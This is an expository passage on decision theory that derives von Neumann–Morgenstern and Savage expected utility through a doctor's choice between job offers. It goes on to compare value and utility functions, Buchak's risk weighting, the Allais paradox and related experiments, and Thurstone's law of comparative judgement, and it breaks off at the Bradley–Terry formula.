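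The usual defence of transitivity is that someone who violates it can lose money and get nothing in return. Suppose the doctor finds Boston at least as good as Los Angeles, and San Francisco at least as good as Boston, but strictly prefers Los Angeles to San Francisco. If she holds an offer from Los Angeles, she should be willing to swap it for Boston and then swap Boston for San Francisco. She should then pay a small fee to get Los Angeles back, which leaves her with her original offer and less money. The argument assumes that she will trade whenever the new option seems at least as good, and that she does not foresee the third trade.

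Continuity implies that for any outcome, however bad, a small enough chance of it is worth taking for a modest gain. Many people say they would never risk their lives for $10, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, even though crossing carries a tiny chance of being killed by a car. Some still reject continuity despite this example.

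The case for independence is that the shared part of two gambles should not affect the choice between them. Suppose a wheel sends the doctor to Chicago with chance 0.4 whatever she chooses, and otherwise to the city she has picked, either Boston or Los Angeles. Her pick matters only if the wheel does not send her to Chicago, so if she prefers Boston to Los Angeles, she should pick Boston. Independence is nonetheless the most disputed condition, because in a case devised by Allais, many people break it without seeming irrational.

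*Preference* also requires the agent to be indifferent between two gambles that give the same outcomes with the same overall chances, even if one takes two spins of the wheel and the other takes one. Someone who enjoys the suspense of a second spin would violate this condition. Other presentations build it into their definition of a gamble.

### From the conditions to the numbers

San Francisco is the doctor's best outcome and Ann Arbor her worst, so we set the ends of the scale at u(San Francisco) = 1 and u(Ann Arbor) = 0. Independence implies that, between two gambles over only these cities, she prefers the one with the higher chance of San Francisco. Suppose one gamble gives her an 80 per cent chance of San Francisco and the other 70 per cent. Both include a 70 per cent chance of San Francisco and a 20 per cent chance of Ann Arbor. They differ only in the remaining 10 per cent of cases,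 where the first gives her San Francisco and the second gives her Ann Arbor.

Next we find the gamble that matches each city. One exists by continuity, and only one, because raising the chance of San Francisco always makes the gamble better. Earlier we supposed that the doctor would match Boston with a 70 per cent chance of San Francisco. Suppose that on reflection she settles on 75 per cent, so that she is indifferent between Boston for certain and a gamble with a 75 per cent chance of San Francisco and a 25 per cent chance of Ann Arbor. Then u(Boston) = 0.75. Her direct comparisons gave Boston 0.60 on the same scale, and in the next section we ask which figure, if either, measures how good she thinks Boston is. Suppose also that she matches Los Angeles with a 55 per cent chance of San Francisco, and Chicago with a 25 per cent chance.

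It remains to show that averages of these numbers rank all the other gambles correctly. Take an even chance of Boston or Los Angeles:

1. By independence, we can replace Boston with its matching gamble, and the doctor will be indifferent to the change.
2. By independence again, we can do the same with Los Angeles.
3. The only possible outcomes are now San Francisco and Ann Arbor, and the overall chance of San Francisco is ½ × 0.75 + ½ × 0.55 = 0.65.

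The original gamble is therefore exactly as good as a 65 per cent chance of San Francisco, and 0.65 is also the average of the utilities of Boston and Los Angeles. An even chance of San Francisco or Chicago has an expected utility of ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.25 = 0.625, so she must like it slightly less. The same replacements reduce any gamble over the five cities to a chance of San Francisco equal to the gamble's expected utility, and she prefers higher chances to lower ones.

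The construction also shows why only the zero and the unit of the scale can be chosen freely. Suppose ranking gambles by their average w, for some other function w, also matches the doctor's preferences. Because the doctor is indifferent between Boston and its matching gamble, w(Boston) must equal 0.75 × w(San Francisco) + 0.25 × w(Ann Arbor). If w(Ann Arbor) = 1 and w(San Francisco) = 5, then w(Boston) = 4, and w = 4u + 1 for every city. Choices between gambles therefore give an interval scale for just five cities, whereas comparisons of improvements would need a richer set of options.

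An outcome outside the original range can be added without changing the utilities already assigned. If the doctor later considers Seattle and prefers it to San Francisco, the analyst can ask what chance of Seattle, with Ann Arbor otherwise, would make her indifferent between that gamble and San Francisco. If she answers 80 per cent, then 0.8 × u(Seattle) = 1 and u(Seattle) = 1.25.

Computers have checked proofs of the theorem. Parsert and Kaliszyk (2018), in *Von-Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Theorem*, formalised it and showed that the conditions are necessary as well as sufficient for an expected-utility function to exist. Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, formalised it again in the proof assistant Lean 4, using the construction above, but Li's continuity condition is too strong. It requires that whenever A is at least as good as B, B is at least as good as C, and A is strictly better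 than C, some mixture of A and C is strictly better than B. If B is A itself, some mixture of A and C must be better than A, but independence makes every such mixture worse than A. So nobody with even one strict preference can meet Li's conditions. Lean's check that the conclusion follows from the premises doesn't guarantee that anyone can satisfy them. Requiring B to lie strictly between A and C removes the conflict.

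We can measure people's utilities by assuming that they maximise expected utility and working backwards from their choices. *Preference* answers the objection that this is circular by pointing out that scientists infer other hidden quantities from their effects in the same way. The method can also fail. If the doctor said that an even chance of San Francisco or Chicago was better than an even chance of Boston or Los Angeles, no utilities would fit all her answers, and the analyst would have found that they violated one of the conditions.

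### When nobody supplies the chances

Most choices, unlike bets on roulette, do not come with known probabilities. A mountaineer deciding whether to try for a summit may have weather statistics for the region, but she still has to judge whether they apply to that day. The statistician Leonard Savage dealt with such cases in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). Bradley (2014), in *Decision Theory: A Formal Philosophical Introduction*, credits Ramsey with the first axiomatic derivation of expected utility, and Savage with the first rigorous derivation of both probabilities and utilities from conditions that are clearly requirements of rationality.

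Savage distinguished three things. States are ways the world might be that the agent cannot control, such as rain or no rain. Outcomes are what matters to her, such as a comfortable stroll or a miserable wet one. An act assigns an outcome to every state. Going out without an umbrella, for example, gives a very comfortable stroll if it stays dry and a miserable one if it rains. An event is a set of states. Savage put six conditions on preferences between acts:

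- The preferences are complete and transitive.
- If two acts have the same outcome in some event, the preference between them does not depend on what that outcome is. Savage called this the sure-thing principle, and it does the work of independence.
- If the agent prefers one outcome to another, she still prefers it on the supposition that a given event happens, unless she is certain that the event will not happen.
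- If she would rather stake a prize on one event than on another, she would rather do so whatever the prize.
- She is not indifferent between all acts.
- If she prefers one act to another, we can divide the states into finitely many events so small that changing either act's outcome in any one of them does not reverse her preference.

Beliefs come first in the derivation. If the doctor would rather win a prize on rain than on no rain, Savage took her to think rain more likely. To put a number on this, we can compare rain with events made from coin tosses. Ten tosses of a fair coin have 1,024 possible sequences, which she presumably finds equally likely. If she would rather bet on rain than on any 340 of them, but would rather bet on 342 of them than on rain, her probability for rain lies between 340/1,024 and 342/1,024, or about ⅓. More tosses narrow the range further. Once every event has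 a probability, each act becomes a gamble with known chances, and Savage could use von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem to obtain the utilities. The expected utility of an act f is then

U(f) = u(f(s₁)) × P(s₁) + u(f(s₂)) × P(s₂) + …,

where P(s) is the probability of state s and f(s) is the outcome of f in that state.

We can infer an agent's beliefs from her bets only if a prize is worth the same to her in every state where she might win it. Someone who likes lemonade more in hot weather might choose a bet that wins her lemonade if it is hot over one that wins it if it is cold, even if she thinks cold is more likely. Savage's framework can handle this with more specific outcomes, such as "lemonade in hot weather". But his theorem also requires every way of assigning outcomes to states to count as an act, including one that gives her "lemonade in hot weather" when the weather is cold. The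 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this an internal tension in the theory, since the agent has to rank more impossible acts as the outcomes become more detailed.

The sure-thing principle raises a similar difficulty, because it is reasonable only if the agent's choice does not change the probabilities of the states. A smoker deciding whether to quit cannot use "I live to eighty" as a state, because smoking makes it less likely. She could use her body's susceptibility to smoke instead, but then we must already know which states she thinks her acts do not affect, and we were supposed to derive her beliefs from the theory. Jeffrey's theory avoids both difficulties.

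### The same choices from different beliefs

A harder problem remains even for someone who meets all six of Savage's conditions. Suppose a funding agency will soon decide whether to renew the doctor's grant, and her next job may depend on it. She is indifferent between "San Francisco if the agency renews, Ann Arbor if it refuses" and the reverse. An analyst might conclude that she thinks renewal has a probability of ½ and that how much she values each city doesn't depend on the agency's decision.

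But perhaps she would stay in her new city for six years if the agency renewed and only three if it refused, so where she lives would matter twice as much to her after a renewal. She might then think the probability of renewal is only ⅓. The table shows the two explanations, listing utilities for San Francisco, Boston and Ann Arbor in that order.

| | Agency renews | Agency refuses |
|---|---|---|
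| **Equal worth:** probability | ½ | ½ |
| Utilities | 1, 0.75, 0 | 1, 0.75, 0 |
| Probability × utility | 0.5, 0.375, 0 | 0.5, 0.375, 0 |
| **Longer stay:** probability | ⅓ | ⅔ |
| Utilities | 1.5, 1.125, 0 | 0.75, 0.5625, 0 |
| Probability × utility | 0.5, 0.375, 0 | 0.5, 0.375, 0 |

An act's expected utility is the sum of one product from each column, and the products are the same in both explanations. For example, "San Francisco if the agency renews, Boston if it refuses" has an expected utility of 0.875 in both. The two explanations therefore predict the same choice between any two such acts, so observing more of her bets could not show which is correct.

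*The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli, 2019) shows that if probabilities p and utilities u fit someone's choices, so does any other set of probabilities q that gives no state zero, once we multiply the utilities in each state by p/q for that state. For example, we could give renewal a probability of 0.9 if we made the cities matter nine times as much after a refusal. Savage's conditions allow this because multiplying all the utilities in a state by the same positive number leaves the cities in the same order there, and the change in probability cancels its effect on bets. The lemonade drinker is different because her choices reveal whether she prefers cocoa in the cold and lemonade in the heat. Savage's theorem gives a unique probability function only because he assumed that utilities do not vary with the state, and choices do not test that assumption.

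Ramsey's neutral proposition does not let us rule out the longer-stay explanation. We could dismiss it if the doctor were indifferent between San Francisco with a renewal and San Francisco without one, but the renewal is not up to her, so nobody can offer her that choice. We can observe only that she does not mind whether she bets on the renewal or against it, and both explanations predict that. Baccelli concludes that in this respect Ramsey's approach is no better than Savage's.

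In both explanations, Boston's utility lies three quarters of the way from Ann Arbor's to San Francisco's, whatever the agency decides. So if she maximises expected utility, we can still infer from her choices how she compares the cities within each state. We cannot infer how much the cities matter to her after a renewal compared with after a refusal, or how likely she thinks renewal is. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* argues that representations which fit the same preferences need not be psychologically equivalent. For example, someone who expects a refusal has different beliefs from someone who thinks renewal and refusal are equally likely, even if they always make the same choices.

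The obvious remedy is to ask the doctor how likely she thinks renewal is, or how long she would stay, but that means giving up the common aim in economics of inferring everything from choices. The economist Jacques Drèze proposed looking instead at cases where the agent can influence the event. Baccelli shows that the probabilities only need to vary from act to act, even if the agent has no influence over the event. They also vary in this way when someone is unsure of the probabilities and judges each act by the ones least favourable to it.

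Suppose the doctor thinks the chance of renewal is somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6. If she is cautious, she uses a 0.4 chance of renewal to evaluate a bet that pays off on renewal, and a 0.6 chance to evaluate one that pays off on refusal. To redescribe the bet on renewal with even odds, we have to multiply the utilities by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 after a renewal and by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 after a refusal. For the same utilities to fit the bet on refusal, renewal would need a probability of 0.6/0.8 = ¾ and refusal one of 0.4/1.2 = ⅓. The redescription fails because these probabilities add up to more than 1. This result assumes that utilities do not vary from act to act, and Baccelli adds that a range of probabilities inferred in this way may reflect the doctor's dislike of uncertainty as well as her beliefs. He thinks choices alone cannot solve the problem for someone who simply maximises expected utility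 and cannot influence the event.

Offering someone a gamble can change the preferences it is meant to measure. *Preference* describes trying to measure how much someone values peace in Syria by offering her a choice between peace and a lottery in which she gets either peace or the ability to play the piano. If she believed the offer was real, her view of the world would be very different from the one she has now. Her choice would show how she ranks the options given those new beliefs, which might differ from how she ranks them now.

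## Whether utility from gambles measures how good an outcome is judged to be

The doctor's direct scores put Boston at 0.60 on a scale from Ann Arbor at 0 to San Francisco at 1. Her expected-utility function puts it at 0.75, because she matched it with a 75 per cent chance of San Francisco. Her expected-utility function also gives higher values than her direct scores for Los Angeles (0.55 against 0.40) and Chicago (0.25 against 0.15).

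Theorists have explained such gaps in three ways. Some think the two numbers measure different things, because choices between gambles also reflect how someone feels about risk. Others think only the gambles measure how good she thinks Boston is. A third group keeps 0.60 as Boston's value and thinks she gives a 75 per cent chance a weight of less than 0.75.

### An attitude to risk on top of value

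Suppose someone is indifferent between three oranges for certain and an even chance of eight oranges or none. The gamble offers four oranges on average, so economists would call her risk averse. But suppose she thinks that going from no oranges to three is as great an improvement as going from three to eight. The value she places on three oranges is then halfway between the values she places on none and eight, so she values the gamble at the average value of its outcomes. Dyer and Sarin, who devised the example, call her relatively risk neutral. If she were indifferent between the gamble and two oranges instead, she would be relatively risk averse, and if it took four oranges to make her indifferent, she would be relatively risk prone.

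An even chance of a $100,000 or $300,000 salary averages $200,000, but the doctor found it only as good as $150,000 for certain, so she would give up $50,000 to avoid the gamble. She judged $170,000 to be halfway in value between the two salaries. The first $30,000 she would give up therefore reflects her view that extra salary matters less as it rises, and the other $20,000 reflects her attitude to risk. If she had found the gamble as good as $180,000 for certain, she would have been risk averse about money but relatively risk prone.

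On this account, u is a function of v, which we can write as u = f(v), and the shape of f shows the relative risk attitude. David Bell and Howard Raiffa, two decision theorists whom Dyer and Sarin discuss, argued that a rational person's relative risk attitude should be constant. This means that if every outcome of a gamble improved by the same amount, the value she would accept in place of the gamble would rise by that amount too. For someone who is relatively risk averse, f must then have the form

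f(v) = (1 − e^(−cv)) / (1 − e^(−c)),

where a larger c means a stronger aversion to risk, and the denominator keeps the ends of the scale at 0 and 1. Setting c at about 1.36 gives f(0.60) = 0.75, as the doctor's answers about Boston require. The formula then predicts a utility of about 0.56 for Los Angeles and 0.25 for Chicago. She gave 0.55 and 0.25. Her answers are invented, but if a real person's answers fitted this well, it would suggest that her direct scores and her gambles draw on the same judgements of value.

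Dyer and Sarin conjectured that a person's relative risk attitude is the same whatever she is judging. If so, an analyst could measure a car buyer's attitude to risk on cost and use it to convert her direct judgements of appearance into utilities, even if she could not answer questions about gambles on appearance. The doctor does not quite fit the conjecture. For her, a salary of $150,000 has a utility of 0.5 and, if we draw a straight line between her nearest midvalues, a value of about 0.375, which would make c about 1.

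### Bernoulli's hypothesis

If utility measures how good outcomes are, there is no separate attitude to risk for f to describe. The philosopher John Broome calls the assumption that utility measures this Bernoulli's hypothesis, after the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli, who seems to have made it in 1738. Bernoulli showed that someone can sensibly prefer $100 for certain to an even chance of $200 or nothing, because the second $100 may do her less good than the first. But he still assumed that risk about how much good she gets makes no difference, as Broome points out in *Lessons from economics*.

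The economist John Harsanyi also took utilities from gambles to measure good, and wrote that they express the "subjective importance" people attach to their needs and interests. Broome thinks Harsanyi was misled by the word "utility", which economists use both for a person's good and for any function that represents her preferences. The economist Kenneth Arrow had explained in 1951 why von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not show that these utilities measure good. We could square all the doctor's utilities, which would put Boston at about 0.56, and describe the same choices by saying that she maximises the expected square root of the new numbers. The theorem singles out u because it gives the simplest rule for describing her choices, but the numbers in that rule need not measure good.

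Broome also finds the hypothesis implausible at first sight. Suppose how good a day is for someone equals the number of hours she spends thinking about philosophy. The hypothesis then implies that one hour for certain is no better for her than an even chance of two hours or none. Many people would think the certain hour is better.

He nevertheless offers an argument for it. Calling one amount of good larger than another plausibly means that it counts for more when the two are weighed against each other. The doctor prefers Los Angeles for certain to an even chance of San Francisco or Ann Arbor. Compared with Los Angeles, the gamble offers a possible gain (San Francisco) and an equally likely loss (Ann Arbor). She turns it down, so the loss counts for more. If counting for more is what being larger means, the loss is larger than the gain, and Los Angeles is more than halfway up the scale, which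 is consistent with 0.55 but not with 0.40.

Broome calls this argument weak by itself, because she might turn the gamble down only because risk to her good is bad in its own right. He thinks a theorem of Harsanyi's makes it much stronger. The theorem has three premises:

- What is better for each person, among uncertain prospects, satisfies the conditions of expected-utility theory.
- What is better overall satisfies them too.
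- If a prospect is better for someone and at least as good for everyone else, it is better overall, and if two prospects are equally good for each person, they are equally good overall.

Broome (1991) defends the first two in *The Coherence of Good*. All three together imply that we can represent what is better overall by adding up people's expected utilities. The differences in utility that determine which gambles are better for one person therefore also determine how to weigh a gain for one person against a loss for another.

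Suppose two doctors have the same utilities, which match what is good for them, and a planner treats them alike. The planner can send both to Los Angeles, or one to San Francisco and the other to Ann Arbor. The utilities add up to 1.10 for Los Angeles and 1 for the split, so Los Angeles is better. Their direct scores add up to 0.80 and 1. Somebody who thinks the direct scores measure good can still favour Los Angeles, but has to say that less total good is better when it is more evenly spread. Prioritarians take this position, because they give extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off. On Bernoulli's hypothesis, Los Angeles contains more good. Broome concludes that, given the theorem, prioritarians and utilitarians disagree about how to measure wellbeing, and that prioritarians need to provide an alternative measure.

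The economist Peter Diamond argued against the second premise with a case like this. If only one of two doctors can go to San Francisco, and it makes no difference overall which one goes, expected-utility theory implies that tossing a coin is no better than simply picking one of them. But tossing a coin seems fairer. The philosophers Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve object more generally that fairness matters when we weigh one person's gain against another's loss, but not when we weigh one person's possible gain against her own possible loss. Broome replies that they must say which premise is false, and that they appear to accept all three.

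Dyer and Sarin start from direct judgements. They proved that if a group ranks outcomes that are certain by adding up values, and gambles by adding up utilities, everyone in it must be relatively risk neutral, which they consider an extremely strong requirement. They also describe the condition one person must accept for u and v to agree. Suppose a coin toss decides which city the doctor goes to. When she judges whether getting Boston instead of Chicago on heads is a bigger improvement than getting San Francisco instead of Boston, the city she would get on tails must not affect her answer. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions do not require this, because they concern preferences between whole gambles, not strength of preference.

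Broome's argument is about how good outcomes are for a person. It applies to how good the doctor judges them to be only if her preferences follow those judgements and she means by "a bigger improvement" what he proposes. She may mean something else, since nobody had mentioned chances or other people when she said that going from Chicago to Boston was a bigger improvement than going from Boston to San Francisco. If the aim is to record that judgement, 0.60 does so, but 0.75 may not.

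### Giving chances less than their full weight

In 2013 the philosopher Lara Buchak published a theory in which a 75 per cent chance of an outcome need not contribute 75 per cent of its utility. Her agent has utilities and degrees of belief, and also a risk function r, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as her willingness to trade chances of something good for risks of something bad. To value a gamble, we start with its worst outcome and add each possible improvement, multiplied by r of the chance of getting at least that much. For a gamble that gives A with chance p and something worse, C, otherwise, this comes to

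u(C) + r(p) × (u(A) − u(C)).

If r(p) = p, this is the ordinary expected utility. If r(0.75) = 0.60, the doctor's 75 per cent chance of San Francisco is worth 0.60, the same as her direct score for Boston. She can know that the chance is 75 per cent and still give the 25 per cent chance of Ann Arbor more weight than its probability.

The philosophers Stefansson and Bradley (2019), in *What is risk aversion?*, object that a separate risk function makes attitudes to risk wholly distinct from desires. They prefer to count chances among the things people want. On their account, the doctor may care more or less about a one-percentage-point rise in the chance of ending up in Ann Arbor, depending on how high the chance already was.

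### Which further answers would decide

The doctor's answers about Boston, Los Angeles and Chicago fit all three explanations. Buchak's rule can match the last two with r(0.55) = 0.40 and r(0.25) = 0.15. More questions of the same form would not help us choose between the explanations, because whenever f turns a value into a utility, we can choose an r that turns the utility back into the value. The explanation that uses f and the one that uses r will then agree about every gamble between San Francisco and Ann Arbor.

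Expected utility and Buchak's rule give different answers when the prizes change. The analyst could ask the doctor what chance of Boston, with Ann Arbor otherwise, would be as good as Los Angeles. If she maximises expected utility, the answer must be 0.55/0.75, or about 73 per cent. On Buchak's rule with the direct scores, r(p) × 0.60 must equal 0.40, so r(p) is ⅔. This is more than r(0.75), so the chance must be above 75 per cent. If r is a smooth curve through her earlier answers, the chance is about 80 per cent.

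Salaries allow a sharper test, the tradeoff method, which Abdellaoui, Barrios and Wakker (2007), in *Reconciling introspective utility with revealed preference*, used in an experiment. The analyst offers the doctor two gambles. One gives her a one-in-three chance of $100,000, and $80,000 otherwise. The other gives her a one-in-three chance of a higher salary t₁, and only $60,000 otherwise. The analyst adjusts t₁ until she is indifferent. If w is the weight she gives to a one-in-three chance of the better outcome, then

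w × (u(t₁) − u($100,000)) = (1 − w) × (u($80,000) − u($60,000)).

Next the analyst replaces $100,000 with t₁ and finds the salary t₂ that restores indifference. The right-hand side of the equation is unchanged, so the step from t₁ to t₂ is as large in utility as the step from $100,000 to t₁. This holds whatever w is, because every question uses the same chances. The analyst can continue in equal steps of utility up to $300,000 and see which salary lies halfway in utility.

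| Explanation | Boston's value | Chance of Boston that matches Los Angeles | Salary halfway in utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate attitude to risk | 0.60 | 73% | $150,000 |
| Bernoulli's hypothesis | 0.75 | 73% | $150,000 |
| Weighted chances | 0.60 | About 80% | $170,000 |

If the halfway salary were $170,000, the doctor's utilities would agree with her direct comparisons, and her weighting of chances would explain the gap. The analyst could then measure r by asking her, for various chances of $300,000, which certain salary she considers just as good. *Measuring Belief and Risk Attitude* (2019) shows that such answers determine r uniquely once the utilities are known, provided there are events whose probabilities she is sure of.

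The first two rows of the table use the same u, so no choice between gambles can show which row is right. They differ on whether 0.60 or 0.75 measures how good she thinks Boston is. Evidence has to come from elsewhere, for example from whether the same f links her direct scores to her utilities for cities, salaries and everything else.

### The Allais paradox

A case that Maurice Allais published in 1953 challenges both explanations that rely on expected utility. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, people choose first between the gambles L₁ and L₂, and then between L₃ and L₄. Each gamble's prize depends on which of 100 lottery tickets is drawn.

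| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L₁ | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| L₂ | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| L₃ | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| L₄ | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

People tend to choose L₂, which pays $2,400 for certain, and then L₃. No utility function fits both choices. If L₂ has a higher expected utility than L₁, then

u($2,400) > 0.01u($0) + 0.33u($2,500) + 0.66u($2,400),

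and taking 0.66u($2,400) from both sides leaves

0.34u($2,400) > 0.01u($0) + 0.33u($2,500).

If L₃ has a higher expected utility than L₄, subtracting 0.66u($0) from both sides gives the same inequality with its direction reversed. The contradiction arises for any u, whatever the amounts of money or the shape of f.

One reply is that the choices are mistakes because they break independence. If we cover up the column for tickets 35 to 100, the two choices are identical, so someone who takes L₂ should also take L₄. If she understands this and still wants L₂ and L₃, an analyst can call her irrational or look for a theory that allows her preferences.

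Another reply is that the table describes the outcomes badly. Someone who chose L₁ and drew ticket 1 would know that she had given up a certain $2,400, and might deeply regret it. With L₃ she would probably have won nothing anyway. If "$0 with regret" and "$0" are different outcomes, they can have different utilities and the contradiction disappears. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that redescribing outcomes in this way could explain away any violation of the theory, including Maurice's preferences about holidays. The reply is more convincing when the person choosing says that she would feel the regret, and some people who choose L₂ and L₃ may not expect to feel it.

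Buchak's theory permits both choices without changing the outcomes. The smooth curve for r that fits the doctor's answers about cities gives r(0.99) = 0.979, r(0.34) = 0.214 and r(0.33) = 0.207. For simplicity, the utility of these sums is assumed to be the number of dollars. L₁ offers a 99 per cent chance of at least $2,400 and a 33 per cent chance of $100 more, so it is worth 0.979 × 2,400 + 0.207 × 100, or about 2,370, which is less than the 2,400 of L₂. L₃ is worth about 517, which is more than L₄ at about 514. Both preferences are possible because a drop from certainty to a 99 per cent chance lowers the weight r about three times as much as a drop from 34 to 33 per cent.

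Weighting chances in this way can make someone prefer either of two equally good options to a coin toss between them. The doctor is indifferent between Boston and the gamble with a 75 per cent chance of San Francisco. Suppose a coin toss will decide which of the two she gets. She then has an 87.5 per cent chance of at least Boston and a 37.5 per cent chance of San Francisco, which on the same curve is worth about 0.56. Both options are worth 0.60, so she would rather have either one than toss the coin. Bottomley and Williamson (2024), in *Rational risk-aversion*, argue that this preference is irrational. They propose a different theory, weighted linear utility, in which she would be indifferent to the coin toss and her attitude to risk could vary with how much is at stake. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this theory too can accommodate Allais's choices.

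### Experiments that compare the two functions

Researchers have often asked the same people for direct comparisons and for choices between gambles. Fleisher (1985) reviews several early studies in *A New Measure of Attitude Towards Risk*. Allais reported both functions for four people from a 1952 experiment, and the functions differed for all four. Two other studies involved choosing a job, as the doctor's problem does. In Gregory Fischer's 1977 study, the hypothesis that u was just a rescaling of v failed for five of ten people. In Imran Currim and Rakesh Sarin's 1984 study, u and v differed for 30 of 43. In *Empirical and theoretical relationships between value and utility functions*, Barron, von Winterfeldt and Fischer (1984) derived the formulas that can connect u and v when each combines several attributes by adding or multiplying. They then compared people's answers for the two functions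 in Fischer's data and found that the answers differed.

Careless answers alone are unlikely to explain these differences, at least in military decisions. Using data on such decisions, Klimack (2002) found in *Robustness of Multiple Objective Decision Analysis Preference Functions* that the error in eliciting the functions was significantly smaller than the gap between them.

There is less support for the idea that a person's attitude to risk stays the same from one decision to another. Roman Krzysztofowicz tested this in 1983 with six experts on water resources, who considered how much water to release from a reservoir. He first obtained their values for different amounts of water when the supply matched the plan. He then obtained their utilities in two uncertain situations, one after a very low forecast and one after a very high one. The results supported a constant relative risk attitude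 within each situation, but three of the six experts switched between risk averse and risk seeking from one situation to the other. Fleisher suggests that the forecasts may have caused this. Most amounts look like gains after a low forecast and like losses after a high one, and people tend to take more risks to avoid losses.

Keller (1985), in *An empirical investigation of relative risk aversion*, compared u and v in 29 cases and found them the same in only three. People were relatively risk averse in just ten, and the same person's attitude differed between attributes, which counts against the conjecture that it stays the same whatever she is judging. Smidts (1997), in *The relationship between risk attitude and strength of preference*, questioned 253 farmers about uncertain prices in two consecutive years. An exponential relation between u and v fitted their answers better than a straight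 line, as Bell and Raiffa would have predicted, but most of the farmers were relatively risk seeking. The average attitude did not change significantly between the years, but individual farmers' attitudes in the first year were only weakly related to their attitudes in the second, so an analyst could not safely reuse the first year's c.

Klimack and colleagues (2015), in *An Empirical Examination of Multiple Objective Risk Attitudes*, again found that value and utility differed, this time in a decision that did not involve money. Of the five families of functions they tried for converting one into the other, an S-shaped curve worked best. They did not observe constant relative risk aversion. An f with one constant, like the one that fitted the doctor's three cities, may therefore be too simple for many people.

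Many of these gaps could have arisen because people weight chances. According to Abdellaoui and colleagues, the classic comparisons all assumed that people maximise expected utility, so any weighting of chances would appear as a difference between u and v. Weighting would explain the farmers' results only if most of them gave the better price more weight than its chance.

To test the idea, Abdellaoui and colleagues questioned 47 economics students at a French university about imaginary sums of money. The students first answered tradeoff questions, which produced six equal steps in utility, from 5,000 francs (about $830) to an average of 26,810. The researchers then asked them to compare improvements directly. Starting with the first step, from 5,000 francs to an average of 8,048, they asked what sum would be an equally large improvement on the higher amount, and repeated the question from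 each new answer. The two sets of answers did not differ significantly at any step.

Thirty-four of the students also named the certain sum that was as good as a two-in-three chance of their highest amount, with 5,000 francs otherwise. The average was 13,329 francs. Under expected utility, that sum must have a utility of ⅔, but according to the tradeoff answers, the sum with that utility was 18,023 francs. Earlier research had found that people on average give a two-in-three chance a weight of about 0.51. With that weight, the sum they named would have a utility of only about ½, which the tradeoff answers placed at 14,244 francs. After correcting for the weights, the researchers could no longer detect a difference between the methods (p = 0.6, compared with p = 0.001 before). They add that Peep Stalmeier and Thom Bezembinder found similar agreement in 1999 when people judged how much of their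 time they would spend suffering from migraine.

This is the best evidence here that direct comparisons and gambles can measure the same thing, and it favours weighted chances over a separate attitude to risk. But it is weaker than it appears from the p-values. The first step in the direct comparisons came from the tradeoff answers, so the two curves had to coincide there. By the sixth step, the direct comparisons had reached 30,161 francs, about an eighth more than the tradeoff answers, and a larger sample might have shown that this gap was real. The correction also applied one average weight to every student. Abdellaoui and colleagues report that the data for individual students were too noisy to give significant results, so two students whose functions differed in opposite directions could have cancelled out. Keller made comparisons case by case, but none of these studies repeated them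 with the tradeoff method.

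## Estimating a value function from inconsistent judgements

So far, the doctor has given the same answer whenever the analyst asked the same question, but real people often do not. If the analyst asked her on a hundred different days whether she would rather live in Boston or Los Angeles, she might pick Boston 73 times and Los Angeles 27 times. This split gives information about how strongly she prefers Boston, because she would probably waver less if she thought it was far better. We would lose that information if we treated the 27 answers as mistakes and recorded only that Boston is better.

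### Thurstone's law of comparative judgement

In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone explained how to turn such wavering into a scale. He assumed that how good an option seems to someone varies around a typical value from one occasion to the next, and that she picks whichever option seems better at the time. If the variation follows a bell curve, we can use the share of times she picks the first of two options to estimate how far apart their typical values are, relative to the size of the variation. A share of 50 per cent means the typical values are equal, 84 per cent puts the first option one standard deviation ahead, and 98 per cent puts it about two ahead.

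Write x for this number of standard deviations, S₁ and S₂ for the typical values, σ₁ and σ₂ for how much each one varies, and r for the correlation between the two variations. The law is then

S₁ − S₂ = x × √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂).

The square root is the standard deviation of the difference between the two options' perceived values. It is smaller when those values rise and fall together, as when a generous mood makes two samples of handwriting both look better than usual. In the simplest version of the law, every option varies equally and r is zero, so the gap is about 1.41xσ. The result is an interval scale that uses the size of the noise as its unit.

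Thurstone said that the bell curve was not an assumption about a single judge, because he defined the scale as the spacing that produces that curve. The definition can still fail a test, because the same spacing has to produce a bell curve for every option.

### How serious are these crimes?

In *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values*, also from 1927, Thurstone applied the method to moral judgements. He gave 266 students at the University of Chicago a list of 19 offences, including vagrancy, forgery, kidnapping and homicide, arranged in all 171 possible pairs. The students underlined the more serious offence in each pair and guessed when the two seemed equal. He wanted to know how serious the students thought the offences were, whether or not they were right.

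About 75 per cent of the students thought forgery was more serious than bootlegging. Thurstone converted each such percentage into standard deviations, then combined each offence's results against all the others to place it on the scale. He set the zero at vagrancy, the lowest offence. All four sex offences ranked above all the property offences. Rape ranked first and homicide second, although 56 per cent of the students judged homicide more serious when they compared the two directly. Thurstone thought this discrepancy might just reflect unreliable data.

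He then used the scale to predict what share of students had called one offence worse than another. Seduction, for example, had a value of 2.27 and forgery 1.56. From these values and the spread of judgements about each offence, he predicted that 83 per cent of students would call seduction worse, and 82 per cent did. Some other predictions were off by 6 or 7 percentage points, and a few by 8 or 9. He had fitted the scale to the same answers, but a good fit was not guaranteed, because the scale summarised 171 shares with only 19 values and 19 standard deviations.

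Thurstone's law describes one person who judges the same pair many times, but he applied it to students who each judged each pair once, a weakness he admitted. The 75 per cent for forgery could mean that every student wavered, or that three quarters of them firmly thought forgery worse and the rest firmly disagreed. The scale therefore describes the group and may not match any one student's judgements. Asking one person repeatedly avoids this problem, but she may remember and repeat her earlier answers.

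### Predicting one comparison from two others

In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a similar model with a simpler formula. If s(x) and s(y) are the scores of two options, the chance of choosing x over y is

1/(1 + e^(−(s(x) − s(y)))).

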